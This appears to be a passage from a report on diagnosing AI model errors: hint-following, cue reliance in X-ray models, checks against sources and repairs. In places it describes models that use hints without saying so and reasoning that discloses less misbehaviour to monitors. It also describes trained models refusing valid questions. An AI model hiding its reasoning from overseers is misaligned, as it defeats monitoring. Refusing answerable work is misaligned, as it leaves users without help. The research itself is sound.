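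Dhoot and Hao found a similar pattern in 11 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, testing each on 60 questions. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it would have chosen that option by chance. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. For hints that required calculation, it was at most 5 points, and models that followed these hints usually wrote out the calculation. This doesn't show that the models would always disclose such a hint, because they may have been unable to work it out or may not have tried.

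Other experiments change or cut short the reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models given altered reasoning still reached the right answer on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they followed the written steps even when these were wrong. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mainly test recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before it appeared in the text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, after which the remaining steps do not change its probability.

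When a model gets a long calculation wrong, its trace is worth reading to find the first false step. The trace may be less useful when the model gets a birthplace wrong, because it may have settled on the answer before writing any of its reasons. Models differ in which problems they can solve without written steps. Most of the models in Dhoot and Hao's tests needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

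Newer models may also disclose less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. OpenAI was testing for misbehaviour, so the finding may not apply to ordinary mistakes, but it is a reason not to assume that one version's disclosure rate holds for the next.

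### Asking for evidence that someone can check

Models have described missing images in detail, so a fluent account of the evidence doesn't show that the model used it, or even had it. Asking the model to quote or locate its evidence is more useful, because the investigator can check the reply against the source.

For a document, the request might be: "Copy the sentence that gives this address and state which page it is on. If no sentence gives it, say so." The second sentence is included because a request that assumes the quotation exists makes the model more likely to invent one. The investigator then searches for the quotation in the file the model received, allowing for differences in line breaks and punctuation. If it isn't there, the model made it up, although the original answer may have been based on another part of the document. If it is there, the investigator still has to read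 the surrounding lines, which may show that the address is old.

A genuine quotation doesn't prove that the model relied on it, since the model could have found a suitable sentence after answering. To check, the investigator can delete that sentence from the document and ask the original question again.

To test whether an image reached the model, the investigator can ask for a detail that is hard to guess and that the question doesn't reveal, such as the examination number printed on an X-ray. Asking whether the X-ray shows the left or right wrist would be a poor test, because a guess is right half the time. A correct number shows that the image, or text containing the number, reached the model, but not that the model based its report of a fracture on the image.

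If the answer rests on a fact learned in training, the investigator has no supplied source to search. The model can name a publication, but it may invent one, as it did with the non-existent court cases in the lawyers' example. So the investigator has to find the publication independently and read the relevant passage. If the passage supports the answer, that shows the answer is right, but it doesn't show that the model learned it there.

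## Combining the tests into a diagnosis and checking it by repair

Each test leaves several explanations open, but together the tests can rule out most of them. The order matters because an early result often shows which later tests are worth running. It also makes sense to start with checks that need no model calls, since testing a single cue properly can take about a hundred calls.

### An order of work for outside testers

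The table is for an investigator who can send prompts and read answers but has no access to the model's weights or training data. A call is one prompt and its answer.

| Step | Reason for its place | Rough number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the reference answer, the log and the file the model received | A grading error or a failed upload may explain everything | 0 |
| 2. Send the identical prompt 10 times | Later changes mean little unless one knows how much the answer varies anyway | 10 |
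| 3. Remove the evidence, then try a blank and a wrong item of the right kind, with 10 runs of each | The result shows whether to look for a cue in the text or in the evidence | 30 |
| 4. Reword the question 10 ways, with and without an invitation to say "I don't know" | A right answer may show that the model has the knowledge, and the wordings that work may suggest a cue | 20 |
| 5. Edit the likeliest cue, with 30 runs each of the original, the edit and a control edit | This test costs the most, so it should wait until the others have narrowed the search | 90 |
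| 6. Repeat any edit that seemed to work, with 30 new runs of each version | Testing several cues produces false alarms | 60 |

The full sequence takes about 210 calls for one error and one suspected cue, and each further cue adds about 90. If the user supplied no document or image, the investigator can skip step 3. Reading the reasoning traces from step 2 requires no extra calls and may reveal cues to edit.

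For a system that searches documents, an investigator may be able to locate the fault from the log before sending any new prompts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes checking whether the retrieved passages contained the information needed and whether they support the model's answer. If they lacked the information, the search failed. If they had it but don't support the answer, the model failed to use it. If they had it and support the answer, the reference answer or the grader is probably wrong. In a simulation of 600 wrong answers with planted causes, this rule classified 306 as search failures and 260 as model failures, and left 34 undecided. It matched the planted cause in 91 per cent of cases, but it may do less well on real errors, which can have several causes at once.

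The control edit in step 5 is especially important for images, because editing software can leave marks of its own. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) subtracts the effect of the control directly:

reliance on a cue = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a matched control edit

On two models, placebo edits shifted the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object in question did. Someone should also check each edited image for unintended changes. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used software to add diseases to chest X-rays. Radiologists found that for most conditions other than an enlarged heart, the software also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50 per cent of images. If a model's diagnosis changes after such an edit, the enlarged heart may be the reason.

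### What weights and training data add

An investigator with access to the weights can look inside the model for candidate cues. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an automated agent that labelled internal features activated by chest X-rays and scored how likely each was to be a spurious cue. High-scoring features included chest drains, heart monitor leads, text at the top of the image and the black strip along its bottom edge. A radiologist might suggest the drain but would be less likely to think of the strip. The investigator still has to test each candidate.

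A chest drain is a tube that removes air or fluid from around a lung. Doctors use one to treat a pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into that space, so drains are common in X-rays that show the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) attached probes to successive blocks of a chest X-ray model and compared patients with and without drains. The model's confidence in a pneumothorax stayed low until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for patients without one, though in the second group it was higher for those with a drain. The drain thus seems to add to the model's confidence without replacing the signs of disease. Because these were different patients, comparing an X-ray with a copy edited to add or remove the drain would give better evidence.

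A developer who has the training data can count how often drains appear with and without a pneumothorax. This shows whether the suspected correlation exists and whether there are enough exceptions to retrain the model with. It also helps predict whether collecting more data would be useful. Since doctors use drains to treat the condition, X-rays from more hospitals would probably contain the same correlation. If the misleading cue were instead a printed marker that only one hospital uses, data from other hospitals would weaken its correlation with the condition.

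### Reading the results together

| Results | Diagnosis they support | Rivals they leave |
|---|---|---|
| The answer varies, rewording doesn't reliably correct it and no cue edit has an effect | The model lacks the fact and guesses | An ambiguous question; a cue that only narrows the guesses; a fact the model has but can't recall |
| Some rewordings give the right answer, and do so again on new runs | The model has the fact, but the original prompt didn't bring it out | An easy guess; a rewording that removed a cue or added a hint |
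| The answer is stable, stays the same without the evidence and changes when a cue in the text changes | Cue-driven and ungrounded | An edit that changed something else; other cues that also contribute |
| The answer changes without the evidence, and also when a cue in the evidence is edited out | Cue-driven, through the document or image | A faulty edit; an edit that removed genuine evidence |
| The answer is stable, stays the same without the evidence and follows no tested cue | Ungrounded, with no cue found | An untested cue; a learned falsehood; a finding the model can't recognise |
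| The answer changes without the evidence but follows no tested cue | Misreading, missing knowledge or faulty reasoning | An untested cue in the evidence; a mistake in the evidence itself |
| The answer changes without the evidence but not when a conflicting item replaces it | The model recognises the subject and gives the usual answer for it | A change the model overlooked; a replacement that is harder to read |

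The last row describes a common failure. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test with pictures edited so that, for example, an animal no longer had the usual number of legs. Qwen-3B counted correctly in 138 of the 197 original pictures, but after the edit it gave the old number in 131 of those 138. When the question was worded differently, it failed in the same way in 120 of 132 cases. The model may well have used each picture to recognise the animal and then recalled how many legs such animals have. Removing the picture and editing it can therefore give different results.

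If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model may also have failed to detect the edit. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that vision-language models often report an essential part as visible after someone has removed it from the image. Before concluding that a drain doesn't affect the answer, the investigator should ask the model, in a new conversation, whether the edited X-ray shows one.

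A model that can't recognise a finding may appear to ignore the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B on 432 X-rays that showed a pneumothorax, and neither model reported one in any of them. Qwen described the lungs in one of these X-rays as fully inflated. Such a model may answer "no pneumothorax" whether it is given the right X-ray, another patient's or none, so the unchanged answer doesn't show whether it uses the image. The study treats grounding as undefined for a model whose answer never changes. Questions about other findings in the same X-rays would show whether the model uses them at all.

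### A batch of 100 errors

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has logged 100 errors by an AI assistant that answers questions about chest X-rays. Two radiologists answer the same questions without seeing the assistant's answers and find that the reference answer was wrong in 10 cases, which leaves 90 real errors.

The investigator runs each of these cases 10 times with the X-ray and 10 times without it. A wrong answer counts as depending on the image only if it appears in at least five fewer of the 10 runs without the X-ray. By this rule, 60 answers depend on the image and 30 do not.

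For the 30 wrong answers, the cue is most likely in the text. The investigator tries three edits, such as replacing "Where is the pneumothorax?" with "Does this X-ray show anything abnormal?" Eighteen of the answers change when the wording is edited, and the other 12 don't change with any of the tested cues. For the 60 answers, the investigator edits a chest drain out of the image and makes a control edit of the same size elsewhere. Removing the drain changes 24 of these answers and leaves the other 36 the same.

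| | Same answer without the image | Answer depends on the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows a tested cue** | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| **Follows no tested cue** | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| **Total** | 30 | 60 | 90 |

So 42 errors are cue-driven, 12 are ungrounded with no cue found, and 36 are neither. The 18 errors in the top left cell are both cue-driven and ungrounded in the image, so adding the 42 cue-driven errors to the 30 ungrounded ones would count those 18 twice. The 24 drain errors also lack support, but those X-rays contained the evidence for the right answer, as did the photograph of the cow on the beach.

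The 36 remaining errors may come from misreading, missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. To tell these apart, the investigator can ask the model to describe the finding and then ask, in a text-only question, what such a finding means. If both answers are right but the diagnosis is wrong, faulty reasoning is the likely cause.

These tests take about 4,800 calls, compared with almost 19,000 for the full sequence on all 90 errors, but they misclassify some errors. If the model gave a wrong answer in half its runs whatever the edit, a drop of five or more in ten would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. That would produce about one false drain error among the 60 and two false wording errors among the 30. Small real effects are easier to miss. If removing the image cut the rate of a wrong answer from 90 to 60 per cent, the rule would usually count it as unchanged, so the count of 30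 may be too high.

Faulty edits add to the uncertainty. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), people checked 141 automatically edited images and their descriptions, and judged 87.9 per cent correct. At that rate, about seven of the 60 drain edits would be wrong.

### Why "no cue found" is a remainder

The count of 12 depends on how many cues the investigator tested. Suppose later tests show that the patient's age in the referral note moves 4 of the 12 and a hospital's marker on the image moves 9 of the 36. The totals become 55 cue-driven errors, 8 ungrounded ones with no cue found and 27 that are neither, although the causes of the errors haven't changed. A report should therefore list the cues tested and describe 42 as the number of cue-driven errors found so far.

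Testing a real error log for misleading cues can leave most of the errors without a confirmed cue. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with 11,225 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave to multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-4o suggested a spurious cue for 1,717 of them, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They confirmed the cue if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on images with the cue. This left 124 cases, or 1.1 per cent of the original errors.

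That is not an estimate of how many errors came from cues, because nobody ran the image test on the other 11,031. The test was also fairly lenient. If a cue had no effect and a model answered half of the images correctly, a gap of at least three images out of ten in the expected direction would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show such a gap about 35 per cent of the time. The remainder can therefore shrink because chance gaps are mistaken for effects of cues.

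### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

A diagnosis predicts which errors a repair will fix and which will remain. If the drain caused the 24 errors, breaking the link between drains and pneumothorax should correct many of them but few of the 12 errors with no known cue. If both groups improve equally, the repair probably worked for a more general reason. Kim and colleagues' labels passed a similar test, since the same methods repaired far more semantic illusions than confabulations.

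Some errors would disappear without any repair because answers vary between runs, so the investigator also needs to know how many. Running the old and repaired systems side by side on the same cases accounts for this, and testing on new cases shows whether the repair works beyond the errors that prompted it.

A placebo repair can show that a repair worked for a reason other than the one being tested. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) replaced the first error in long answers about obscure subjects with the correct fact. This halved the number of errors that followed, but a false replacement worked just as well, so the improvement did not depend on the replacement being correct. The paper concludes that the original mistakes came from missing knowledge and that the model's commitment to its first error led to more.

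*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends re-evaluating repaired outputs with the measure that detected the error and sending persistent errors to the next level of checking or to a person. This is a sensible minimum, but the measure may miss new mistakes. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single errors into medical answers and had a language model grade both versions against a list of criteria. The scores often stayed the same, and in one example the inserted error was a hundredfold overdose. Criteria written for a known type of error and checks against retrieved sources caught more of the errors, but both also flagged some of the original answers.

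A repair can also remove an error by changing too much. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) compares two systems that edited the same 150 drafts using the same evidence. With one system, the score for how well sources supported the text rose 12.9 points, but the edits fully preserved the draft's intent in only 16 per cent of cases. With the other, the score rose 8.0 points and the edits preserved the intent in 90 per cent of cases.

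### Supplying documents

If a model lacks a fact, adding a verified passage to the prompt should correct its answer. Huang also suggests trying a false passage and moving the true one within the prompt. If moving it changes the answer, adding more documents could make things worse.

Supplying documents works well for facts that a model could not have learned. On FreshQA, a test that includes questions about changing facts, search results raised GPT-4's share of answers correct in every detail by 47.0 percentage points. Going from one search result to five added 9.2 points, while going from ten to fifteen added only 2.0. Liu and colleagues expect retrieval to help most when the reference is an outside source made up mainly of individual facts.

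When adding a document doesn't fix an error, that result also helps identify the cause. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) found in pilot runs that a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals to answer when the retrieved text contained the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the model had the right document but wrongly added two of its figures together. More documents wouldn't correct either error. The refusals call for a change in when the system declines to answer, and the addition error calls for a calculator or a check on the answer.

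### Breaking the link between cue and answer

For the drain errors, accuracy should rise where the drain misleads the model and fall where the drain used to help it. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, found both effects in an image classifier. They trained it on X-rays in which most patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and most of the others did not. On cases where the drain misleads (a pneumothorax without a drain, or a drain without a pneumothorax), the classifier's AUROC was 0.23, much worse than guessing, compared with 0.995 where the drain helps.

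They explain this as a difference in starting assumptions. Suppose 75 per cent of training images with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 25 per cent of those without one. The model then gives every patient with a drain a higher score. With r for the score and π for the share of cases in the patient's group, this formula puts both groups on an equal footing:

adjusted score = (r/π) / [r/π + (1 − r)/(1 − π)]

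Scores can be adjusted for whether the patient has a drain, so that 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without one both become 0.5. Kina and Petersen fitted such an adjustment from validation images without retraining the network. The AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 where the drain misleads and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 where it helps. The repair's success also refines the diagnosis, because it means the network must already have contained information about the disease itself. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data helped less. The test set had only 100 images, and the adjustment requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

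Someone who can't retrain the model can average its answers over edits of the cue. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a second model rewrite a text once for each value of the cue, for example with male and with female names and pronouns, and average the first model's probabilities across the rewrites. In the drain example, the average of 0.75 and 0.25 would again be 0.5. They prove, under assumptions about how the data arise, that a plain average ranks cases as well as the best predictor that ignores the cue, although its probabilities may be too high or too low. On two text classification benchmarks, a version that also chooses the weights often performed nearly as well as models retrained on balanced data. If the diagnosis already rests on the same cue edits, the success of this repair adds little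 evidence, and retraining is a more independent check.

Yang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their generated images, in which the cue was present but the correct answer contradicted it. On about 25 questions with other cues, which the model hadn't seen in training, accuracy rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent. Training on the original photographs raised it only to 45.6 per cent. Overall performance fell by 14 per cent after the retraining on generated images, which suggests that the cues had been helping elsewhere. Because the improvement carried over to new cues, the repair supports the view that the model relied on some cue, but it doesn't identify which one. Telling the model to watch for spurious features helped less. It raised accuracy on the full set from 37.9 to 51.6 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for guessing.

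Retraining can also overcorrect. Cooke and colleagues mixed edited X-rays with real ones, which largely stopped their model from treating one disease as a sign of another. But each edited image added only one disease, and the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

### Training models to decline

If a model answers without evidence, training it to decline in such cases should help. In an October 2026 study, Ahmed and colleagues found that the outcome depends on which kinds of bad input the training includes. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rate of mirages fell to 0.4 per cent on blank images and 3.5 per cent on images from another field, but it was still 24.4 per cent on wrong images from the same field. The share of valid images on which the model failed to answer rose from 2.6 to 14.8 per cent.

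They also varied the training examples in the second stage of their method, using 500 other questions:

| Training examples | Mirages on blank images | Mirages on wrong images, same field | Mirages on wrong images, another field | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
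| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on valid images alone made mirages almost universal. The training answers were very short, and their brevity may be part of the reason, since an instruction to answer directly had a similar effect on the original model. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blanks but not on wrong images. A team that checked this repair only with blanks would think it had succeeded, so the check should also include a wrong image, such as another patient's X-ray.

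A fall in errors can also come simply from answering less:

errors per question = share of questions answered × error rate among the answers

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 30 wrong. After training, it answers 60 and gets 18 wrong. Its errors have fallen from 30 to 18 per cent of all questions, but 30 per cent of its answers are still wrong, so it is no better at choosing which questions to answer. Ahmed and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off. The training runs that produced the fewest mirages also produced models that refused the most valid images. In one of two runs of InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9 per cent, but the model refused 44.3 per cent of valid images and its accuracy on them dropped from 52.9 to 35.9 per cent. Adjusting the probability of the first word of a refusal changes this balance without retraining. For one Qwen run, this adjustment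 cut refusals of valid images from 29.2 to 10.0 per cent but raised mirages from 6.0 to 10.3 per cent.

Without access to the weights, a customer can add an instruction to decline, but this had a greater downside than training in the same tests. It cut Qwen's mirages to 7.0 per cent but made it refuse 38.0 per cent of valid images. A separate program that checks whether the image fits the question did better, with 6.0 per cent mirages and 25.8 per cent refusals. However, the program can only block answers, and the system using it answered 38.4 per cent of the valid questions correctly, compared with 45.4 per cent for the trained model.

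These results suggest that this repair would help the X-ray assistant only in some cases. Learning to decline should help with those of the 30 ungrounded errors in which the X-ray was missing, blank or another patient's. If the right X-ray arrived and the assistant ignored it, there is little reason to expect this training to produce a correct diagnosis. In the four Qwen runs, accuracy on valid images was 47.0 per cent before training and between 45.7 and 52.6 per cent afterwards.
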